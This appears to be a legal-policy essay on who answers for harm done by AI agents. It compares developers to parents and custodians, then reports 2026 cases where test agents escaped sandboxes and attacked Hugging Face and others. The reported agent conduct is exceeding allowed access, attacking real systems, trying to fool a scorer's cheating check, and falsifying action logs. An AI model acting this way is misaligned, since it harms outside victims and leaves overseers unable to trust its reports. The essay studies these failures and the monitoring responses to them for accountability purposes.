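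In September 2024 Colt Gray, then 14, killed two students and two teachers in a school shooting in Georgia. His father, Colin, became the first parent of an American school shooter to be found guilty of murder. *Father of Georgia school shooter sentenced to 15 years in prison* (Levenson, Rosales and Sayers, 2026) describes what Colin knew. In May 2023 sheriff's deputies came to his home because the FBI had received a tip about an online threat to shoot up a school. Colt denied making the threat, and the deputies could not confirm it. That Christmas Colin gave Colt a semi-automatic rifle. He kept guns in an unlocked closet, and Colt sometimes kept the rifle in his own bedroom. At his trial Colin admitted knowing that Colt had been violent and had a school shooter's photograph on his wall. He also knew that a few weeks before the attack Colt had sent a text saying that if something happened,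 "the blood is on your hands".

The jury took less than two hours to convict Gray on all 27 counts, including two of second-degree murder and two of involuntary manslaughter. Prosecutors wanted 80 years in prison. On July 30, 2026, Judge Nicholas Primm sentenced Gray to 15, and his lawyer said he would appeal. Primm accepted that Gray had not known about the attack and had not wanted anyone hurt. But according to WHIO's *Father sentenced to 15 years in prison in Georgia high school shooting*, he said that "the warning lights were flashing brighter and brighter" and that gun locks would have kept Gray out of court.

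Prosecutors did not charge Colt's mother. The district attorney called her conduct morally reprehensible, but she had lost custody of her son, did not live near him and had not given him the gun. School staff went to stop Colt that morning but confused him with a student who had almost the same name. Their mistake didn't clear Gray, whose own failures came earlier.

Gray and the Crumbleys had been warned about their sons, but they had also put a weapon within their sons' reach. In a third case, still pending when SAN's *Georgia school shooter’s father sentenced to 15 years in prison* appeared, Wisconsin prosecutors say that Jeffrey Rupnow gave his daughter guns and the code to the gun safe before she killed two people at her school. A developer does something similar if it sees a model look for ways around its network restrictions and then runs the model with live passwords and an internet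 connection. That doesn't mean the developer has committed a crime. The convictions are few and rest on extreme facts, and how a jury treats a father who arms his son is little guide to how it would treat an engineer. But the convictions do suggest that people who were warned of a danger have a poor defence if they say they never thought it would happen.

### The borstal boys and the yacht

The leading English case on people who let others escape began on Brownsea Island, in Poole Harbour, in September 1962. A group of trainees was working there from a borstal, an institution that held young offenders and tried to reform them through training. Three officers had orders to keep them under control but, according to the claim that followed, went to bed. Seven trainees boarded a yacht, set it moving and hit another, which belonged to the Dorset Yacht Company. They then boarded that yacht and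 damaged it further. All seven had criminal records, and five had escaped from borstals before.

The company sued the Home Office, the ministry in charge of borstals. The ministry replied that its officers owed the public no duty to stop trainees from doing damage, however careless the officers had been. The courts therefore asked whether the company could win if it proved its account. A generation earlier it would have had little hope. The Court of Appeal's judgment, *Dorset Yacht Company Ltd v Home Office*, gives the example of a warder who forgets to lock a cell, so that a prisoner gets out and burgles a nearby house. Lawyers used to think that the prisoner's own decision "snapped" the chain of causation between the warder's carelessness and the burglary.

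The House of Lords rejected that view by four to one in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970). Lord Reid said that the ministry would be paying for damage that followed from its officers' own carelessness, when they knew what was likely to follow, and not for what the trainees did. He cited an 1889 Scottish case in which a promoter had advertised a balloon landing. The balloon came down in a farmer's field, and the crowd broke the fences and trampled the crops. It was obvious what a crowd would do, and the court let the farmer's claim against the promoter go ahead.

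Lord Reid thought the later act had to be "very likely to happen", not just foreseeable. He pointed out that anyone who buys a lottery ticket can foresee winning, but nobody would call winning the probable result. Weinrib, in *Causation, Care and Criminals*, found this shift from foreseeability to likelihood startling, and objected that Lord Reid had based it on only two of the many cases on the subject. Later judges struggled with it too. In the Court of Appeal's *Lamb v Camden LBC* (1981), a council's work on a road had left a house empty, and squatters did almost £30,000 of damage. The owner could not recover the money from the council, although squatters were a foreseeable risk. One difference from the borstal case is that the council never had any control over the squatters.

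Whether a harmful act by an AI system is "very likely" depends on whether one considers a single task or many. In the earlier hospital example, the chance of an intrusion by the agent during any single task was under 1%, which Lord Reid might have called a mere possibility. Over a full day's tasks, an intrusion was practically certain. The full-day figure is the right one for a developer deciding whether to release a system, because that decision covers all the tasks together.

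The other judges explained the duty and its limits differently. Lord Pearson based it on the principle that "control imports responsibility". Lord Morris warned that an escape would not prove carelessness, because borstals deliberately gave trainees some freedom. Lord Diplock, the most cautious, would have protected only people with property near the place of detention that the trainees were likely to take or damage while escaping. He reasoned that everyone risks being a victim of crime, including crime by prisoners who have served their sentences, so it would be arbitrary to compensate only the victims of escapers.

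"Near" is hard to define for a model with an internet connection, because it can reach millions of computers equally fast, whatever their distance. It might reasonably mean the systems that the model was connected to, or had a reason to attack in order to finish its task. For the trainees on Brownsea Island, the boats were both close by and the only way off.

### Therapists, parole and the limits of liability

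Six years later a California court dealt with a keeper who had much less control. Prosenjit Poddar was an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley in 1969. According to the lawsuit, he told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman, unnamed but easily identified as Tatiana Tarasoff, when she came home from Brazil. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They did, but they thought he seemed rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered that nobody take further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

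In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), a majority of the Supreme Court of California held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim once they know, or by the standards of their profession should know, that a patient is seriously dangerous. That might mean warning the victim or calling the police. Psychiatrists' organisations objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The judges replied that they were asking for ordinary professional skill, not perfect predictions. In this case the therapists had predicted the killing. The court also thought that saving lives justified some unnecessary warnings.

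But the same court held that the therapists could not be liable for failing to have Poddar confined, because a state statute gave public employees immunity for that decision. It also held that the police owed Tarasoff no duty, because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar.

The Supreme Court of California set a further limit in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). A county had released a violent juvenile offender, James F., into his mother's custody for a temporary stay. According to the complaint, he had told officials he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood if they let him out. Within 24 hours he killed a boy who lived a few doors away. The county was immune from liability for the decision to release him. The majority also found that it had no duty to warn anyone, because James had not threatened a particular child.

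The majority quoted a calculation about predicting violence. Suppose one person in 1,000 will kill, and a test sorts killers from everyone else with 95% accuracy. Among 100,000 people, it will pick out 95 of the 100 killers, but also 4,995 people who would never have killed anyone. Fewer than 2 in 100 of those it picks out are dangerous, so nobody could justify locking them all up.

The same arithmetic applies to developers who test for rare dangers, so many of their alarms will be false. But the consequences of a false alarm are very different. Imprisoning 4,995 harmless people would be a terrible injustice. Delaying a harmless model costs its developer money and deprives its users of some benefits, which may be considerable if the model is good at medicine, but it doesn't take away anyone's liberty.

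The courts' other reasons for protecting release decisions are also weaker for AI. Parliament and the Californian legislature had given officials the job of weighing public safety against a prisoner's rehabilitation, and judges did not want to redo that work. Prisoners also have to be released when their sentences end. A company that sells a model has no such public task, and it doesn't have to release the model by a set date.

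### The rules applied to a developer

| What courts look at | Parents | Custodians and therapists | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | A minor child in their care; in France, parental authority is enough | Trainees under guard; a patient in treatment | Full custody in a sandbox, a great deal on their own servers, none over copies of published weights |
| Knowledge of the tendency | Gray knew about the violence, the photograph and the text | Five of the seven trainees had escaped before; Poddar announced his plan | Test results, logs from internal deployment, incidents with similar models |
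| Ability to control | Lock up the guns, get the child help | Keep watch at night; warn the victim | Retrain, monitor, remove tools, delay or withdraw; almost nothing after an open-weight release |
| Access to the means | A rifle as a present | Boats within reach of the camp | Internet connections, passwords, tools, switched-off safeguards |
| Foreseeable victims | Fellow students and teachers | Boat owners nearby; Tarasoff, but not an unnamed child | Users and the owners of systems within reach, rarely anyone a developer could name |

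A developer running a model in its own sandbox meets every condition except perhaps the last. It has more control than any parent, and it wrote the test reports itself. After an open-weight release, the developer no longer has custody or control of the model, so its responsibility depends almost entirely on what it knew when it published the weights.

The requirement of a foreseeable victim would help developers most, because they can rarely say in advance whom a model will harm. Two judges dissented on this point from the Californian ruling, *Thompson v. County of Alameda*. They argued that the murdered boy was a foreseeable victim because he was a young child in the neighbourhood, and that whether anyone could have identified him mattered only to whether a personal warning was practical. The dissenters have the better argument for AI, because a stronger sandbox or a later release protects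 everyone, and the developer can provide either without knowing who would be harmed.

### Where the comparison fails

Developers have far more influence over a model's character than parents have over a child's. Parents pass on genes they didn't choose, then compete with friends, teachers and the internet for influence. Developers pick the training data, decide which behaviour to reward and can start again if they dislike the result. They still don't fully control what comes out, as Matthias argued.

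A developer can also experiment by putting a copy of the model in 500 artificial situations, studying the results and deleting the copy. Gray could only find out what his son would do with a rifle by giving him one. A developer may therefore be careless not to know something that a parent could be forgiven for not knowing. Tests can mislead, because a model may behave differently when it detects one, but parents face a similar problem when teenagers hide things from them.

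Another difference between a model and a child is that a model can run as many copies at once. Suppose a human assistant makes a certain dangerous mistake once in 100,000 tasks. At 5,000 tasks a year, the assistant will make it about once in 20 years. A model with the same error rate that handles a million tasks a day will make it ten times a day. The care that is ordinary for one child or one employee may be far too little for a system that works at this scale.

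Finally, developers sell what they make. Parents are treated leniently partly because every society needs people to raise children, and few would do it if any damage their children caused could ruin them financially. A company can include the expected damage in its price or decide not to sell. All of these differences suggest that developers should bear more responsibility than parents, at least while they still control the system. Rules about dangerous animals and escaping substances, which don't require proof of carelessness, may be a closer match in some cases.

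### What creators owe to what they create

Parents have duties to their child as well as to outsiders, and some philosophers think that developers might one day have similar duties to an AI system. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza made this case in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015). They begin by claiming that if an AI system had the same psychological and social characteristics that matter morally in humans, such as the capacity for joy and suffering, it would deserve similar moral consideration. Being made of silicon or having been designed would not be a relevant difference.

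They then argue that the AI's makers would owe it more than they owe a human stranger. The makers brought it into existence and shaped what it is like, so they are directly responsible for how well its life goes. The relationship would resemble that of a parent to a child, or perhaps of a god to its creatures.

Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that the makers of such a system may not switch it off whenever they like, even if its life has been worth having up to then. One objection is that the system should be grateful, since it would not exist without its makers. They reply that nobody accepts this reasoning about children. If a couple have a child while privately planning to kill him painlessly when he becomes too expensive, they have not done him a favour, even if he enjoyed every year he had. That seems right, but the argument assumes that an AI system can suffer, and nobody knows how to establish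 whether one can.

If some systems did have interests of their own, confining them could harm those interests, which the rest of this comparison leaves out. Lord Diplock noticed the same tension in the yacht case. The officers' relationships with the boat owners and with the trainees could conflict, since strict custody protected the boats but did nothing to reform the boys. A therapist who warns a victim likewise breaks a patient's confidence, and the Californian judges put the victim's life first. A developer with duties to both the public and the system could follow those judges and keep a dangerous system confined, while treating it as well as confinement allows. The best way to avoid the conflict is not to create systems with interests of their own before anyone knows how to keep them both safe and well, and Schwitzgebel and Garza have advised against making AI whose moral status is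 unclear.

### When would a creator's responsibility end?

A parent's duty to control a child ends at adulthood, when the parent loses the power to control the child and the child becomes able to answer for what it does. A developer might hope that its duty to control an AI system would also end if it lost the power to control the system, or if the system became able to answer for what it does.

Developers who lose control of a system are still responsible for it if they gave that control away, for example by publishing the weights. The same is true of parents. Robert Crimo Jr. sponsored his son's application for a gun licence. The son was an adult when he killed seven people at a parade near Chicago in 2022, so his father no longer had any right to control him. The father still pleaded guilty to seven counts of reckless conduct for that earlier help.

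Other people can take over part of the responsibility. If a customer strips out a model's safeguards and retrains it to steal, most of the blame belongs to the customer. The developer is also responsible for making this easy if such misuse was likely and a reasonable precaution would have prevented it. As more people modify the model, we can infer less from its behaviour about the original developer's decisions.

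An AI system cannot take over responsibility from its developer under present law, which treats AI systems as objects. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) explain in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that when an object causes harm, lawyers trace the harm to a person or treat it as an accident of nature. To answer for itself, a system would need to understand why it should not harm people, change its conduct when they blamed it, and have assets of its own to pay compensation. It would also have to be clear which system was responsible. If one of 10,000 identical copies commits a fraud, the others have done nothing, but they may well be disposed to do the same.

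A legislature could declare an AI system a legal person, as it does with companies. Alexander and colleagues distinguish this type of legal person, which the law creates, from human beings, whose personhood the law only recognises. Company-style personhood arranges who owes what to whom. It would not make a model any more able to understand a reason or accept blame, and it could let a developer put a risky agent into a separate legal person with no money. Even if a model could answer for its own actions, a developer that had rewarded it for winning by any means would still have to answer for the model's cheating.

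## What happened when models escaped from tests in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not released the main model behind the attack and did not intend to. By August 5, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had also disclosed tests in which models reached real systems outside the exercise. Nobody had ordered these intrusions, so blame depends on what people decided about the tests beforehand and what they knew at the time.

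### How OpenAI set up the test

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can find and exploit a weakness in software. An agent passes a task by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that stop customers from using them for cyberattacks. It also let some agents reason for far longer than a customer's agent can. Most of the trouble came from agents running on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents.

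Measuring a model's full ability can justify switching off the filters, but it can't justify going without monitoring, because monitoring doesn't affect the model's score. OpenAI was already using automatic monitors to read its models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but it did not run them on these tests.

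Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. The test included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might have no solution. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. OpenAI had given very persistent agents problems that they perhaps could not solve honestly, and had not trained them well enough to stop and say when they were stuck.

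Finally, the engineers let agents in the sandboxes install software from a shared internal server. That server was connected to the internet, so the sandboxes were only as secure as the server.

### The warnings from May to July

The first signs appeared during training, weeks before the test. On May 8 an agent whose task depended on online files tried to reach the internet through the shared server and failed. Four days later another agent left a note on the server asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and wrote their own, and soon agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were using the server as a message board. By May 26 some agents had reached the internet. Around then, an OpenAI team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access.

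On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym took administrator control of the server. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Staff investigated, traced the activity to the test, and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

This decision is the hardest to excuse because people could see what was happening and could have stopped it. The agents were supposed to attack the targets in their tasks, which did not include OpenAI's own server. Those people may have thought the agents were only doing what they were supposed to do in a hacking test.

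The agents kept the server so busy that it failed late on July 4. On July 5 OpenAI opened a security incident, and its responders discovered that agents had taken control of the server. The responders took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses they had found. On July 6 they reported the main flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the server's software. The cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

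OpenAI says the leaders responsible for this response did not know that the message board existed. But one team had seen it in late May, and the people who handled the June 27 alert had seen it again. The June responders had already worked out much of what was happening, but the people who decided to restart the tests did not have those findings. They repaired the server without understanding why agents had been attacking it.

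Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as both missing warning signs and failing to act on them. The difference matters for blame because the staff on June 27 knew of the signs and did not act, while the leaders on July 5 mostly missed them, although they could have asked for the earlier reports.

### Hugging Face found the attack first

On July 8 agents reached the internet again, through server flaws that OpenAI did not know about. They set up a new message board and began looking for material about ExploitGym on other companies' sites. Between July 11 and 13 they ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private collections of code and gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's network. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably outside their task but carried on, while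 others refused to take part. Nobody at OpenAI knew that any of this was happening.

Hugging Face detected and ended the attack without OpenAI's help, using an open-weight Chinese model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. It knew by then that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack, but wrote in the announcement that the model behind the agent was "still not known", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attackers had obtained OpenAI's data.

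The agents had meanwhile turned to OpenAI's own research systems, which set off an alert on July 19. The investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and on July 20 they contacted Hugging Face so it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with its own breach. OpenAI realised only then that its agents were the attackers, and it said so publicly on July 21.

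OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out if the agents had left its systems alone, because no alarm went off while they were attacking someone else.

OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens of further incidents, including attacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). In some, agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users. In June, agents had also taken over pages of a German wiki to exchange messages. One agent made a backup page while the wiki's administrator was deleting the others (eSecurity Planet, *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*). OpenAI kept quiet about this case for weeks while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, and is now working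 on rules for disclosing such incidents.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. This was far more than three people could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

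METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it in case it checked how they had obtained a flag and failed them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Early news reports assumed that the agents were trying to steal the answers, but the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of finding one another.

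The investigators also found that in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the record of its actions. These attempts were small experiments and easy to spot, but developers rely on such records to judge whether a model is safe and to reconstruct what an unsafe model did.

The inquiry had narrow terms. OpenAI set the period, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, explained in a summary with the same title that the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text, though METR says it marked any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that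 it chose some of its wording partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) points out that OpenAI also did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether anyone told the agents to stay away from other companies' systems.

The investigators studied the agents but not the managers, which is the most serious limit on what their work can show about responsibility. OpenAI is the only source for what the team saw in May, why the run continued on June 27 and who approved the restart on July 7. Its account is unflattering enough to be believable. But plane crash investigators would expect to interview the people on duty and read their messages, and the airline wouldn't get to decide which weeks were relevant.

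### Would better monitoring have stopped the attack?

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today, the system in the replay alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

The result is encouraging, but it probably overstates how well the system works, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from this attack to make its monitors better at recognising the same kinds of behaviour. A new escape with unfamiliar behaviour would be a better test.

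An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on June 27 nobody stopped the run. OpenAI therefore now requires staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule may do more good than the new software, because engineers no longer have to justify interrupting an expensive experiment.

OpenAI also stopped its frontier training for about two weeks and removed the shared server from its research sandboxes. It now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning in all training and testing where the model has tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that played a smaller part in the attack.

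### One contractor's mistake affected three developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 23 its staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs, and by the next day they had found six in which a Claude model got into real systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the runs affected three organisations, and the earliest incidents happened in April. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

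Irregular, a company that Anthropic had hired to test its models, ran the environment. Anthropic supplied the models without the filters and monitoring that protect its public products. It told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open, so the models could get online without breaking out of the environment.

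The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 considered that the internet might be real but persuaded itself otherwise. It published malicious software on a public site, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. A newer research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the company had nothing to do with the test. The newer model's decision to stop may be a sign of progress, but three uncontrolled cases are too few to show it.

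Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure in the models' alignment, meaning how well their conduct fits what people intend. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company gave more weight to the models' conduct, faulting them for reasoning towards a convenient conclusion and for being willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The later account is more convincing, because a misconfigured network explains how Opus 4.7 reached a real company but not why it kept attacking after recognising that the company was real.

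On August 5, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another organisation's systems during a test by Irregular. A spokesperson for Irregular told Reuters that this was the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had reported, according to The News. Irregular had also told OpenAI on July 29 that OpenAI's models had exploited a real website whose name happened to match a fictional target's.

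Three competing developers had relied on the same contractor to keep their models off the internet. Irregular made the mistake in its environment, but the developers had chosen to lower the safeguards and could have insisted on proof that the environment was closed. Somebody could have checked this before the first run by trying to open a public web page from inside it. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is the right attitude for a company that decides who gets its models without safeguards. Two days after Meta's disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter asking Mark Zuckerberg how Meta governs decisions to reduce safeguards during tests.

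### AISI gave its agents the internet on purpose

AISI was also testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI, in a simulated network that it ran itself. It connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off filters against cyberattacks. The instructions listed the networks that the agents could attack and some systems that were off limits, but didn't cover what the agents were allowed to do on the open internet.

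The agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* attributes 17 of them to Claude Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained action directed at real people and organisations, although AISI found no resulting harm. In October AISI said, for example, that Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

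AISI noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the activity within about an hour, far faster than OpenAI had. But the test had begun on July 25, four days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Although Anthropic's report did not appear until July 30, AISI already knew that agents in a hacking test might attack outsiders, and it had given these agents access to the open internet.

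Testers have a good reason to give models internet access, because a test without it may underestimate what criminals could do with the model. But they also have reason to supervise the agents more closely and tell them exactly where they may go. Even clear instructions may not be enough. When AISI later replayed the scenario, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

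### The escape of September 20

OpenAI announced tighter controls on August 18. About a month later, another of its agents escaped, this time during training. The agent's task involved searching for information about a blogger, and OpenAI had given it a stored copy of the web instead of live internet access. When its searches failed, the agent found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot.

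The chatbot conversation did little damage, but the escape was serious because OpenAI's argument that the training was safe had wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The argument also assumed that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did catch this one, raising an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

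But the run did not stop automatically, as OpenAI had expected it to, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), somebody ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert was severe enough for the 30-minute rule that OpenAI had announced in August, staff missed the limit by about two hours.

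OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Kahn reports that the research firm Transluce had found evidence of another possible incident that weekend, in which an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions about it.

Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1 after an 11-day pause, with internet access blocked. OpenAI abandoned the training of the model that had escaped. In November it said a central system could now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This addresses the slow shutdown, but only if somebody gives the order.

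| Case | Who supplied the model | Who ran the environment | Who granted internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | OpenAI | Nobody; agents got out through a server that OpenAI had connected |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Anthropic | Irregular | Nobody intended to; the connection was open by mistake |
| Meta's incident | Meta | Irregular | Nobody intended to; the same mistake |
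| AISI's test | Anthropic and OpenAI | AISI | AISI, deliberately |
| September 20 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Nobody; the agent found a gap in the restrictions |

### What later testers could foresee

OpenAI calls this the first known case of agents in separate sandboxes finding one another and attacking another company together. Before these events, a developer could have said with some justification that nobody expected such an attack, but OpenAI's own staff had seen most of its elements by June 27. After July 21, other developers and testers had the essential facts and could no longer claim that such an attack was unforeseeable.

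They also had some idea of how often to expect trouble. In AISI's test, about 8% of runs included an unauthorised action. At that rate, 50 similar, independent runs would have about a 99% chance of including at least one. Anthropic's rate was far lower, at 6 runs in 141,006, but a company that runs so many tests will still see intrusions. Better boundaries should lower these rates, though more capable models could raise them again.

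At the end of August Anthropic published rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against cyberattacks. Before every test, they should check that the sandbox is closed and that the tasks have solutions, and let the model try to escape under close supervision. Their instructions should forbid the model to use the internet, because a model that is only told it has no connection may treat real systems as part of the exercise. They should also monitor each run as it happens and end it if the model goes out of bounds. Anthropic's own system now blocks a suspected escape attempt before it takes effect, ends the task and then alerts a person. A court would still have to decide whether skipping such steps was negligent, but a tester could hardly claim not to know about them.

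OpenAI says its training was already penalising the behaviour that led to the September escape, but the agent did it anyway. Testers therefore can't rely on a model's training to keep it inside the test environment, and they can't be sure they have found every way out. Before a run starts, they need to decide who will stop it if the model escapes, and how quickly.

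## Who has to pay for the damage under the law?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they copied private data and left a clean-up that may have been expensive. A victim pays such costs itself unless a legal rule makes someone else pay. Most of the relevant rules are in tort law, which lets people claim compensation for a wrong even if they have no contract with whoever caused it. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said on July 31, 2026 that his company would not sue for now.

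If Hugging Face had sued, it would at least have had an obvious defendant. Gabriel Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, points out that OpenAI said it was the source of the attack, described its decision to weaken the safeguards and has the money to pay. Other victims may not know whom to sue. In May 2026 RubyGems, a registry of software packages, had to stop accepting new users during an attack that involved hundreds of packages. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), independent researchers later traced the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents, partly because some package names contained "oai". OpenAI said it was investigating.

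### Employers pay for employees, but an AI system is not an employee

If a human employee of OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have had to pay, however carefully it had hired and trained that person. This rule, called vicarious liability, covers only wrongs done in the course of the job. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, gives the example of a nightclub bouncer. The club pays if he breaks a customer's arm by being too rough while working the door, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival.

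The agents resembled the rough bouncer, because they pursued the high test score that OpenAI had set as their goal. But vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong, and under current law only a legal person can commit a wrong. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, explain that nobody can sue an AI system, just as someone hurt by an animal has to sue its keeper instead. Legislatures could extend vicarious liability to cover what AI systems do without declaring them to be persons. Roman slaves were not legal persons, yet a master was fully liable for deals he had ordered a slave to make. For other business deals, he could be liable up to the value of the fund he had given the slave to manage.

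Dickinson Wright, a law firm, thinks that companies are already more exposed than this suggests. The Restatement (Third) of Agency treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so a company cannot argue that its software acted for its own purposes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own bad answer. Even without that defence available to OpenAI, Hugging Face would still have to show that OpenAI had used its software wrongly. Similarly, a man whose chainsaw slips and injures his neighbour usually has to pay only if he was careless. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

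### Hacking laws require intent

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and victims who lose at least $5,000 can sue under it. However, a person must have that intent, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended to get into Hugging Face. English law has the same difficulty. According to an article on Mondaq, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 refers to a "person" who gains unauthorised access, and many English offences require intention.

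Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that a criminal case would probably fail because the company would have to be at least reckless, which he described as being "substantially certain" that the crime would happen and going ahead anyway. Lawyers more often use a less demanding definition of recklessness, which is knowingly ignoring a serious risk. The OpenAI staff who let the test continue on June 27 might come closer to meeting that definition, but the attack they had seen was on OpenAI's own server.

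The gap could widen as AI agents start to hire people. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Joshua Krook (2026) imagines an agent that splits a crime into small jobs and pays people on a freelance platform to do them. A courier who doesn't know that a parcel is stolen has no criminal intent. Neither does a user who asked the agent for something legal, and an AI system cannot have criminal intent. Krook proposes some offences that would not require intent, including ones for developers whose systems harm the public. Punishing people without fault is harder to justify than making them pay compensation without fault, because a conviction condemns them and may send them to prison.

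On October 1, 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that takes a middle course. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* explains that the bill would apply the hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would be civilly and criminally liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. OpenAI was both developer and operator in the Hugging Face case, and it could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, since it was testing that ability. The dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable, as in an ordinary negligence case, but a criminal conviction could lead to prison.

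Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has already brought a hacking claim against OpenAI under California's computer access and unfair competition laws. In its defence, OpenAI points out that it published a technical report, slowed its development work and held back a model. These steps may be to its credit, but the report and the slowdown came after the attack, so they have little bearing on whether OpenAI broke the law in July.

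### Negligence on the Hugging Face facts

Negligence is the most promising claim under current law. Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the breach caused the damage, and that the damage is of a kind courts compensate.

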